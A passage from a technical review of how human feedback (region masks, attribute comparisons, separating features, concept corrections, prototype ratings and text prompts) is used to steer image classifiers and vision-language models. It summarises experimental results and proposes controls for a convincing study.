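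Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as a side effect of disrupting training. A network normally learns which answers are common for each type of question, and relying on them leads to wrong answers on VQA-CP. An extra loss that conflicts with the ordinary one weakens this reliance, regardless of which regions it favours. Consistent with this, HINT with human scores lowered accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent, and both methods lowered accuracy on the standard dataset, where knowing the common answers helps.

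To test the explanation, they replaced the importance scores with a term that makes no reference to the picture:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p,\ y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{BCE}(p,\ 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for judging each possible answer separately as right or wrong. The first term trains the scores $p$ to match the correct answers $y$. The second trains every score towards zero, including the right answer's. Applying the second term to a fixed 1 per cent of the training questions, with $\lambda = 1$, raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9 per cent, slightly higher than with HINT using human scores.

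It is still not obvious why the term works. If a network minimised this loss perfectly on all the questions, it would halve every score. If an answer should score $q$, the loss for that answer is

$$-q\log p-(2-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=q/2$. Halving all the scores doesn't change which answer comes first, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds and not from the solution it aims at. This fits the general account of Shrestha and colleagues, though it also shows how incomplete the account is.

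The human scores did have some effect. HINT lost about 3 points on the standard dataset with human scores and 5 with random ones, although SCR showed no such advantage. Human scores also made the networks more likely to rely on relevant regions. But even after training with them, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones for 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers on VQA-CP. The experiment therefore shows that HINT's gain on VQA-CP didn't depend on the human regions, but not what happens when a network learns to use them, because HINT mostly failed to make the networks do so.

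### Regions that do make a difference

Ying and colleagues answered this criticism with a method that passes the random-region test. VISFIS adds the sufficiency term described earlier and three others to the ordinary loss. With $R$ for the important regions, $x_{-R}$ for the image without them, $a$ for the network's attributions and $h$ for the human scores, the three others rest on these quantities:

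$$\text{uncertainty:}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(U,\ f(x_{-R})\big) \qquad \text{invariance:}\quad \sum_{j\notin R}|a_j| \qquad \text{alignment:}\quad \cos(a,h)$$

The uncertainty term is zero if the network gives every answer equal probability ($U$) once the important regions are removed. The invariance term acts as a rejection. Training raises alignment, which is highest when the network's attributions are proportional to the human scores. Alignment and sufficiency are therefore the terms that most resemble requests to attend.

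Ying and colleagues used one set of computer-generated pictures with exact masks (CLEVR-XAI) and two sets of photographs. For each set, they held out questions whose common answers differed from those in training. The table gives the percentage of these questions answered correctly by a network similar to the one Shrestha and colleagues used.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
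| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random regions | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VISFIS with real importance scores | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VISFIS with random scores | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

On CLEVR-XAI, VISFIS scored 4.7 points higher than the best training method without importance scores. With random scores, it did worse than ordinary training on all three collections, so the choice of region clearly mattered here. VISFIS also improved accuracy on questions with the same common answers as in training, from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent on CLEVR-XAI. Shrestha and colleagues had argued that a network that really used the right regions should improve on both kinds of question. With a different network, LXMERT, the gain on the changed questions was only about one point.

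Ying and colleagues then tested each term separately on the changed CLEVR-XAI questions. Accuracy was 36.8 per cent with ordinary training, 41.6 with alignment, 40.9 with sufficiency, 38.9 with invariance and 38.3 with uncertainty. Both terms that resemble requests therefore did better than the rejection term, contrary to the claim that requests help less. However, more than half of the gain from sufficiency doesn't depend on people choosing the regions, since hiding random regions gave 39.1. Alignment and sufficiency together did no better than alignment alone, but adding the other two terms raised accuracy to 43.8.

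This evidence comes from networks that answer questions about pictures. A detector first finds the objects, and the network receives boxes around them, so it is easier to direct the network to "the horse" than to direct an ordinary image classifier to a group of pixels. Ying and colleagues mention the dependence on boxes as a limitation.

### Better maps and better generalisation

Even if people's regions help, a developer might want to check only whether the map has moved to the right place, without testing the classifier on new conditions. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected a better map to bring better generalisation, or accuracy on images that differ from the training data, and tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

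The first experiment used artificial pictures that contained one or two crosses. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the correct number of crosses in training but the wrong number in the test. The ordinary network relied on the box and got the test images wrong. Across training runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses did better on the test.

The relationship did not hold on chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90 per cent of the sick patients came from one of two X-ray collections, and in the test 90 per cent came from the other. The mask excluded the edges of the picture, where the two collections visibly differed. In the second task, recognising pneumonia, the direction of the X-ray beam predicted illness in training, and this link was reversed in the test. For this task, experts had drawn boxes around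 the signs of pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues compared several ways of using the masks. One scrambles the pixels outside the mask and trains on the result. ActDiff, their own method, shows the network both the full and the scrambled picture and penalises differences between its internal responses:

$$\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{scrambled}})-o(x)\big\|_2$$

where $o$ denotes the values in a late layer. A third method trains a second network to tell the two kinds of response apart, while the classifier learns to make this impossible. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, much as the 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues does.

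The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one (guessing gives 0.5). Overlap is the number of pixels shared by the gradient map and the mask, divided by the number covered by either. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
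| Scrambled outside | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best map but did no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUC, though its map was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. For enlarged hearts, scrambling the image outside the region gave the highest average AUC without improving the map, although its results varied a lot between runs. Viviano and colleagues found the same weak relationship between map quality and AUC with two other kinds of map, one of which measures the effect of covering parts of the image.

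A map and a test score can lead to different conclusions like this for at least two reasons. A difference between hospitals or views may affect the whole X-ray, including the marked area, so the network can use it without relying on a suspicious region. A network can also learn a useful pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. This is especially likely after training on scrambled pictures, because they contain no intact shoulders for the network to learn to ignore.

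When the X-rays contained no misleading correlation, the masks rarely helped and sometimes did harm. On pneumonia, the AUC was 0.76 with ordinary training, 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with scrambled pictures. Restricting the network to the region someone considers important is therefore risky when they aren't sure that a shortcut exists.

Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large changes between training and test. The heart task is also a weak test of expert marking, because the mask was a circle that covered much more than the heart. But Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar mismatch between map and accuracy for HINT. On Decoy MNIST, HINT restored most of the lost accuracy, while the share of the square that was bright on the Grad-CAM map rose from 39 to 47 per cent. On the clothing pictures, that share fell from 35 to 28 per cent, but accuracy didn't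 improve.

Faithfulness accounts for part of the mismatch. Ying and colleagues analysed 4 million predictions by networks trained on CLEVR-XAI, and grouped them by how well each map predicted the effect of keeping or removing regions. Among the most faithful maps, the networks were right about 90 per cent of the time when the map agreed fully with the human one, and about 12.5 per cent when the two disagreed as much as possible. Among the least faithful maps, agreement with the human map had almost no relationship with accuracy.

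These figures compare predictions, so they don't prove that making a map more plausible causes the network to be right. An easy question could produce both a sensible map and a correct answer. The figures do show why a plausible map alone is poor evidence.

Testing the network's behaviour directly doesn't completely solve the problem. Ying and colleagues measured whether each network could answer from the important regions alone, whether it became uncertain without them, and whether its answer stayed the same when other regions changed. They then tried to predict accuracy on the changed questions from these measures. Accuracy on familiar questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the changed ones, and adding the three measures didn't improve the prediction (0.85). A network that can answer from the important regions alone has shown that it can use them, which may be worth knowing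 in itself. But a developer who wants to know how the network will perform in new conditions still has to test it in those conditions.

### Recent vision-language models

Vision-language models from 2026 are much more capable than the networks in these experiments, but the choice of region still affects the result. In *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) chose regions by their effect on models instead of asking people to choose them. A program divides a picture into segments and uses an image generator to repaint one segment at a time. Two large models then answer a question about the altered picture. If repainting a segment makes a model much less likely to give the right answer, the segment is necessary for that model. The final mask contains only the segments that are necessary for both models.

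This produced masks for 2,019 of 5,000 questions. Jojic and colleagues then used them in three existing training methods. The first trains the attention weights to match the mask, the second trains the model to reconstruct the marked region internally before it answers, and the third trains it to crop the picture to that region. For comparison, they also used boxes from three other models that were simply asked to locate the relevant area. Each training method had four tests, which gave twelve comparisons with ordinary training for each source of regions.

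| Source of regions | Better than ordinary training | Overlap with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Repainting | 12 of 12 | 0.74 |
| Molmo2 | 5 of 12 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1 of 12 | 0.38 |
| VisCoT | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |

The largest gain was 3.5 points, when the repainting masks guided the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B on questions similar to those in training. Most other gains were below one point. Boxes from Qwen3-VL-235B and VisCoT usually lowered accuracy, by up to 3.9 points. Not every extra loss on attention helped, at least for these models and tests. The repainting masks also raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 from 74.3 to 77.8 per cent, although it is from a different family than the two models that had selected the regions.

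The sources that agreed most with people were also the most useful, but the human marks covered only 50 questions. The repainting masks also follow the outlines of objects, while the other sources gave boxes, and a more precise outline raises the overlap even if both sources have found the same object. Jojic and colleagues didn't include random regions of the same size and shape in their main comparison, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing the right segment from the benefit of a precise outline.

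Repainting can also select the wrong evidence. For a question about whether an object casts a shadow, the method may mark the object and leave out the shadow. For counting questions, it may mark the background instead of the objects a person would point to, because the image generator can add more objects there and change the count.

Another recent method derives the regions from what the model says about the picture. Self-Saliency, from Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, trains Qwen3-VL-8B to write out its reasoning before it answers. An object detector finds the things mentioned in each step, such as "the red sign". The model then receives a reward for paying attention to them while it writes that step:

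$$\phi = \frac{\text{average attention inside the region}}{\text{highest attention anywhere in the image}}$$

The attention comes from two heads that Berger and colleagues selected because high scores in them correlated with correct answers. The benefit of rewarding attention was modest and uneven. Self-Saliency averaged 64.3 per cent across 25 tests, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward, and did better on 16 tests and worse on nine.

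Berger and colleagues also tried rewarding attention to two other regions, and neither improved on training without the reward. Rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre gave an average of 63.4 per cent, and rewarding attention to objects named in the question gave 63.3. The rectangle tested whether any reward that moves attention inwards might help, since vision-language models attend unusually strongly to the corners and edges of pictures, whereas the regions people mark are mostly near the centre.

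The reward training changed the model's written reasoning more than its attention to the regions mentioned there. Berger and colleagues gave the models from before and after the training the same 200 pieces of reasoning, so that only attention could differ. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention inside the mentioned regions was 46.2 per cent both times. Across all the heads in that layer, it rose only from 61.2 to 62.1 per cent. The model's own reasoning became about a third shorter and mentioned larger regions, which its existing attention could cover more easily.

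The model had therefore met the request mainly by changing its description of the picture. This differs from getting a model to use a region it had neglected, but it may still be useful, since accuracy did rise and a description that matches the model's attention could be easier to check. An image classifier trained with an explanation loss has no text to change, but it can satisfy the loss in other unintended ways, such as by shrinking all the gradients.

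### What a convincing study would need

A study of requests to attend should repeat the training with random regions of the same size and shape as the requested ones, and with regions the person considers irrelevant. The researchers should tune the strength of the loss equally carefully for each version, because a badly tuned control would make the requested regions look more useful than they are. If the control regions improve the classifier as much as the requested ones, the request didn't cause the gain.

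To compare requests with rejections, researchers need four groups of networks: one trained without feedback, one with requests, one with rejections, and one with both. All the groups that receive feedback should use the same attribution method and the same number of marked images. Otherwise, a difference between Grad-CAM and input gradients could be mistaken for a difference between requests and rejections. Using equal numbers of images may still favour the kind of feedback that takes longer to mark, so the study should also report how much time people spent marking.

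The training data should include an informative feature that the network neglects, not just a shortcut that someone could reject. The coloured images of Ross and colleagues would be a good starting point, because a network trained on them learns the corner rule but not the top-row rule. After asking the network to attend to the top row, researchers could test it on images where only the top row is informative and on others where only the corners are. A network that has learned to use the top row as well as the corners should pass both tests, while one that has switched rules should pass only the first. The mask should cover only the neglected pixels. Most masks in the experiments above cover the whole object or everything relevant to the question, including parts the network already used.

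Researchers should test whether the network complied separately from whether it became more accurate. To test compliance, they should cover the marked region in one test and everything else in another, using a different filling from the one in training. These tests also need a control. On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues found that ordinary networks answered 49 per cent of questions correctly from the important regions alone. Training with VISFIS raised this to 77 per cent, but training that hid random regions raised it to 74, so most of the improvement came from training on incomplete images.

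The study should report accuracy on the training images, on new images of the same kind, and on images from changed conditions. As Shrestha and colleagues point out, a large drop in accuracy on the training images suggests that the loss has mainly disturbed what the network had learned. The comparison should also include networks trained simply on pictures with the surroundings scrambled or replaced. Each condition needs several training runs, since some of the methods Viviano and colleagues tested varied more between runs than their averages differed from each other.

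Finally, people who have noticed what the classifier's map leaves out should make some of the marks, because a request that works only with a perfect outline would be of little use to them.

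## Feedback that says why a region matters

When every horse in the training photographs is brown, outlining a neglected horse doesn't specify whether the classifier should use its shape or its colour, or which class the outlined region should count towards. Researchers have tried several kinds of feedback that carry more information, from a short comparison ("its neck is too short") to a written description of the object.

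### Too much or not enough of an attribute

Parkash and Parikh (2012), in *Attributes for Classifier Feedback*, let people reject a label by making a comparison. If a classifier labels a tiger "giraffe", the person can reply that the neck is not long enough. Neck length is an attribute, a visual property that people can name and a program can estimate. Every message has one of two forms: the image is too $a$ to belong to class $l$, or it is not $a$ enough to belong to class $l$.

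The comparison then spreads to other images. For each attribute, a separate program $r_a$ has already learned to estimate its strength, from pairs of images in which one shows more of it than the other. With $x^*$ for the rejected image and $U$ for the pool of unlabelled images, "not $a$ enough to be $l$" adds these examples to the training data:

$$\{(x,\ \text{not } l) : x \in U,\ r_a(x) \le r_a(x^*)\}$$

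The program treats every animal whose estimated neck is no longer than the tiger's as an example of "not giraffe". Some of these labels will be wrong, for instance if a giraffe faces the camera and its neck looks short. A label the person gives directly always overrides one the program inferred.

How many animals a comparison rules out depends on the image. Saying that a tiger's neck is too short for a giraffe's is safe, but it rules out only animals with even shorter necks. Saying the same of an okapi, whose neck is longer, would rule out more animals but might also wrongly rule out a young giraffe. Parkash and Parikh ask only why an image does *not* belong to a class, because one reason is enough to exclude it, while belonging can depend on several properties together, such as the openness, horizon and body of water that make a scene a coast.

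They tested the method on outdoor scenes and photographs of celebrities, with statements chosen by online workers, such as "Zac Efron is too young to be Hugh Laurie". When each image had one label and the person supplied it, the comparisons added little, because the correct label already ruled out every other class. The comparisons helped much more when an image could have several labels. In many cases, the classifier reached the same accuracy with a fifth of the person's time.

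However, the classifier receives the comparison only as extra labels, and nothing in its training refers to necks. If all the giraffes stand on dry grass and the short-necked animals don't, the classifier can fit every new label using only the grass, ignoring the reason the person gave.

### A feature that separates two examples

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduces a protocol in which the person's reason becomes part of the classifier. Each round starts with a new example, such as a seahorse. The program predicts a label, "mammal", and shows an earlier mammal that it treats as similar, such as a horse. If the label is right, the person does nothing. If it is wrong, the person gives the correct label, "fish", and names a feature that separates the two animals, such as living in water.

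The theory assumes that the examples fall into $m$ groups unknown to the program, that all members of a group have the same label, and that each pair of groups with different labels has a yes-or-no feature that separates them. Living in water therefore only has to separate the group of fish that includes seahorses from the group of mammals that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

The program keeps a list of rules and a default label for examples that fit none of them. Suppose the default is "mammal", with the horse as its example. After mislabeling the seahorse, the program adds the rule "if it lives in water, it is a fish". When a dolphin arrives, this rule gives the wrong label, and the person points out that the dolphin, unlike the seahorse, has lungs. The rule becomes "if it lives in water and has no lungs, it is a fish", and the dolphin now gets the default label, which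 is correct.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a mistake bound of $m^2$, which means the program never makes more than $m^2$ wrong predictions, however many examples arrive and in whatever order. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, so the number of mistakes equals the number of conditions. There are at most $m$ rules, because the program starts a new one only for a group that has none. A rule begins with one condition, and each later condition permanently excludes at least one of the other $m-1$ groups, so no rule has more than $m$ conditions.

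With $m = 10$ groups, the program makes at most 100 mistakes. An unfavourable order of examples can force at least $(m-1)(m-2)/2 = 36$ mistakes. Neither number depends on how many features exist, because the program uses only those that the person names.

In a small experiment, the program learned to sort 101 animals into seven classes from a table of 21 features. It made 14 mistakes in the run that Dasgupta and colleagues describe. Another program acted as the teacher and chose randomly among the features that separated the two animals, so a person might do better. The learner also got the features from the table, so it didn't have to find them in a picture.

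*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows that this kind of message can also convey that a feature is absent, which a mask can't. If a program labels a horse "zebra" and shows an earlier example of a zebra, the person can reply that the new animal has no stripes.

Bar Oz and colleagues drop the assumption about groups in their theory. A teacher is any fixed way of labelling examples, plus a fixed choice of feature for each pair of examples with different labels. The program knows only a class of possible teachers. They imagine an adversary who picks the examples and answers so that every prediction is wrong, while at least one teacher in the class remains consistent with all the answers. The dimension of the class is the largest number of rounds for which the adversary can guarantee this. They prove that this dimension equals the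 best mistake bound that any program can achieve without random choices.

Explanations can make the dimension far smaller. Suppose each example is an infinite list of zeros and ones, and the label is the digit at one unknown position. With labels alone, an adversary can force a mistake in every round, but with explanations the program makes at most one. The program predicts 0 and shows a list of zeros until it is wrong. The person then names a position where the new list has a one. The teachers in this class always name the position that determines the label, so the program then knows the rule.

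These guarantees assume that the teacher never makes an error. If the teacher answers wrongly in up to $k$ rounds and the dimension is $d$, a simple algorithm makes at most $(k+1)d + k$ mistakes. For some classes of teachers, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than $(k+1)d - k - 2$. With $d = 10$ and $k = 5$, these bounds are 65 and 53. One bad answer can add about as many mistakes as learning from the beginning. With labels alone, many wrong labels add only about one mistake each. In the worst case, at least, a person who gives reasons has to be more careful than one who gives only labels.

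### Correcting a named concept

Those guarantees apply to programs that already detect features such as lungs or stripes in an animal. An ordinary image network has no such list of features to correct. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) shows why this matters, using handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A network labelled all the training images correctly but only 23 per cent of the test images. Its attribution map was bright over the digit, where a person would want it, so a mask had nothing to correct.

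One classifier has two parts. The first turns the picture into a table that lists each object's size, shape, material, colour and position. The second predicts the class from the table. An attribution method scores the table's entries, so a person can reject a cube's colour and approve its shape. Training then applies an explanation loss to these entries instead of pixels.

To test this, Stammer and colleagues generated scenes of simple objects. Scenes of one class contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey in training but could be any colour in the test. They compared the two-part classifier with an ordinary convolutional network that received a mask of the relevant objects as feedback. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on two datasets, one with three classes and one with seven.

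| Classifier and feedback | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, none | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network, masks | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Two-part classifier, none | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Two-part classifier, correct rules | 91.3 | 95.0 |

Masks made almost no difference on the three-class dataset but added nearly five points on the other. Much of the two-part classifier's lead comes from its design, since it did better even without feedback. Correcting its concepts added about ten points on one dataset and four on the other. This feedback was very generous, because a program supplied the complete rule for each class, including whether each property mattered.

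A person is more likely to send a single message that applies to all images, such as "never use the colour grey". This raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. The results varied a lot between runs, but rejecting a concept can evidently reduce accuracy elsewhere, as rejecting a region can.

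### Keeping and replacing learned parts

Some networks learn parts that people can inspect, without anyone naming those parts in advance. ProtoPNet learns a set of prototypes for each class, each taken from a patch of a training photograph, and classifies a new image by how closely its patches match them. In ProtoPDebug, people label prototypes "valid" or "forbidden", and further training uses these labels as a constraint. For example, a person can label a bird's beak valid and a patch of sky forbidden. Each label applies to every image in which that prototype plays a role.

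*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) introduced R3, a method that replaces the two labels with ratings from 1 to 5. Online workers rated the area a prototype highlighted in a photograph, mainly by how much of it lay on the bird. They could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the part was. A second network, trained on 500 ratings, learned to predict which of two highlighted areas people would prefer, and it was right for 90 per cent of new pairs.

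R3 then improves the prototypes in three steps. With $r(x_i,p)$ for the predicted approval of prototype $p$ on image $x_i$, and $z_i$ for the patch of that image closest to $p$, the first step moves a poor prototype to increase

$$\sum_i \frac{r(x_i,p)}{\lambda\|z_i-p\|^2+1}$$

The first step pulls a prototype towards nearby patches that people would like. A prototype of the sky is close only to other patches of sky, so this step can't improve it. The second step therefore replaces very poor prototypes with random patches from the same class whose predicted approval is high enough. A replacement could show a wing that no earlier prototype covered, so this step comes closest to asking the classifier to attend to a neglected region. The third step retrains the network with its ordinary loss.

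Li and colleagues tested R3 on 200 bird species. With ResNet-50 as the base network, accuracy fell from 78.5 to 56.4 per cent after the first two steps and rose to 80.3 after the third. The improved parts did not raise accuracy until the rest of the network had learned to work with them. Five of the six networks finished 0.8 to 2.0 points above their starting accuracy, and the sixth lost 0.3. Some of these small gains may come from the extra training, because Li and colleagues compared each network with the original rather than with one retrained for as long.

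The ratings also convey less about why a region matters than the word "characteristic" suggests. A highlighted area that lies entirely on the bird starts with a 5, even if that area looks the same in every species. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may also make the opposite error, marking down a texture that looks meaningless to them but helps the network.

### Describing the object in words

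Writing a description takes less effort than rating parts, and one description can serve a whole dataset. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, start from a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". CLIP, the network trained on images with captions, scores how well the phrase fits each training image. Grad-CAM then shows which parts of the image raised that score. The result is a map $A$ with values between 0 and 1, which guides the training of a separate classifier through the loss

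$$\lambda\,\Big|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\,(1-A)\Big|$$

summed over the pixels, where $y$ is the classifier's output. The phrase sounds like a request to attend to the bird, but the loss is a version of the 2017 gradient penalty, so it only rejects everything else. Petryk and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the classifier could find details that CLIP doesn't know. CLIP can find a bird without being able to tell a land bird from a water bird.

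They report that accuracy on the worst-classified group of birds improved by 15 per cent when the background matched the label in every training image. The improvement was 2 per cent on photographs of red meat with unreliable labels.

A map made from a phrase can't separate a horse's colour from its shape either. *Learning to Look* partly addresses this with an edge detector that narrows such a map to the object's boundaries. The narrowed map represents "use the shape" as a set of pixels, but on a coloured digit those pixels are coloured too.

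In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) use text to influence a network while it processes an image. Their system, SteerViT, starts with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers for other programs to use. The encoder they mainly use, DINOv2, concentrates on the most prominent object. If a photo shows a cat and a remote control in a living room, DINOv2 mostly encodes the cat and neglects the remote control. With SteerViT, a person can type "remote control" and get numbers that describe that object instead, without drawing a region.

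SteerViT adds new layers between the existing ones and leaves the original encoder unchanged. In each new layer, every patch of the image draws information from the words of the prompt. If $Z$ holds the features of the patches and $\hat Z$ the information drawn from the text, the layer outputs

$$Z + \tanh(\alpha)\,\hat Z$$

The learned number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the text affects the encoder. It starts at zero, so SteerViT is identical to the original encoder before training. SteerViT was trained on 2.28 million pairs of images and descriptions to predict which patches showed the described object. After training, a user can scale $\alpha$ down to weaken the text's effect.

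For the mosaic test, Ruthardt and colleagues joined four photographs into one square picture, named a type of object in it and measured where the encoder attended. In one mosaic, DINOv2 attended mostly to a pony and an aeroplane. With the prompt "person", SteerViT attended to a barely visible person in another corner. Over 363 mosaics, they used the area under the precision-recall curve to score how well attention separated the named objects from everything else. DINOv2 scored 14.3 per cent and SteerViT scored 50.2 per cent.

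Another of their tests shows more directly that the object named in the prompt affects which object the features describe. They used an image generator to add small objects to photographs of kitchens, parks and other scenes. For a kitchen with a fruit bowl, for example, the encoder's features had to pick out a different kitchen with a fruit bowl. DINOv2 succeeded in 44 per cent of cases and SteerViT in 96 per cent. When the prompt named the wrong object, SteerViT's success rate fell by 48 percentage points.

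A prompt doesn't always improve classification, however. Ruthardt and colleagues used prompts that named only the general category, then trained simple classifiers on the resulting features to distinguish breeds of dog, models of car and types of bird. Average accuracy was 87.7 per cent, compared with 89.0 for DINOv2 without text. These photographs mostly show one prominent object, which DINOv2 would encode anyway.

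### Seven messages about one horse

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a horse "dog", and its attribution map is dark over the horse. This is what a person could send in each format:

| Format | Message | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | An outline of the horse | Depends on the loss |
| Comparison | "Its legs are too long for a dog." | Longer-legged animals become examples of "not dog" |
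| Separating feature | "It's a horse. It has hooves, and your example of a dog doesn't." | The rule for "dog" now excludes hooves |
| Concept | "Use the animal's shape, never its colour." | Attribution moves from colour to shape |
| Part | "Keep the mane, remove the fence." | The prototypes for "horse" |
| Description for training | "A photo of a horse" | Gradients outside the horse shrink |
| Prompt for one image | "The horse" | The features of this image |

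The comparison and the separating feature both specify a property and the class it counts against. The part is tied to a class because each prototype belongs to one. The concept message specifies a property, but the labels determine which classes it counts for or against, unless the person writes a full rule for the class. The two descriptions identify the horse without specifying what about it matters, so they are closer to a mask than to a reason.

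Both protocols collect a reason only when the label is wrong, so if the classifier had correctly answered "horse" because of a source tag, neither the comparison nor the separating feature would be available. The other messages work whether the label is right or wrong, which makes them better suited to a classifier that is right for the wrong reasons.

### The cost of giving reasons

Feedback that names a feature works only if a program can already recognise that feature. Parkash and Parikh needed trained estimators for every attribute, and Stammer and colleagues trained the first part of their classifier on scenes with every object's properties labelled. When they replaced that part's output with a perfect table, the corrected classifier became almost perfect in the test, so most of its remaining errors had come from misreading the scene. If no program can recognise "slight yellowing between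 the veins", a plant physiologist can't usefully type it. She can still mark the yellowed pixels, and a network can learn the pattern from them without having a name for it.

Words can also be ambiguous in ways that an outline is not. "The neck is too short" could refer to the neck's length in the picture or its length relative to the body, and the program will apply whichever meaning its estimator learned. A word can be too general as well. When Ruthardt and colleagues tested whether SteerViT could recognise a particular object, such as one person's mug, a general prompt like "mug" scored 27.9 per cent, slightly below the 29.6 per cent of the encoder without text. A detailed description of the object raised the score to 58.1 per cent.

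People don't always choose the same reason either. Parkash and Parikh asked five workers which of 12 statements best explained why a scene did not belong to a class, and in 18 per cent of cases all five chose different statements. Several statements can be true of the same scene, so the workers may still have agreed about the picture, but the classifier learns something different from each statement.

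Giving reasons can also shift most of the work to the person. A NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper on separating features objected that the method seemed to leave the user to do all the work of producing the model. This is largely true of a list of rules in which the person has supplied every condition, but less true of a single concept that corrects thousands of images or a phrase that guides training on a whole dataset.

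A person could avoid some of the ambiguity by combining a mask with a short phrase. For the brown horses, they could outline the animal they meant and add "shape, not colour" to specify the property. Stammer and colleagues' loss has one term for masks and one for concepts, so it could accept both, but their experiments corrected only one at a time.
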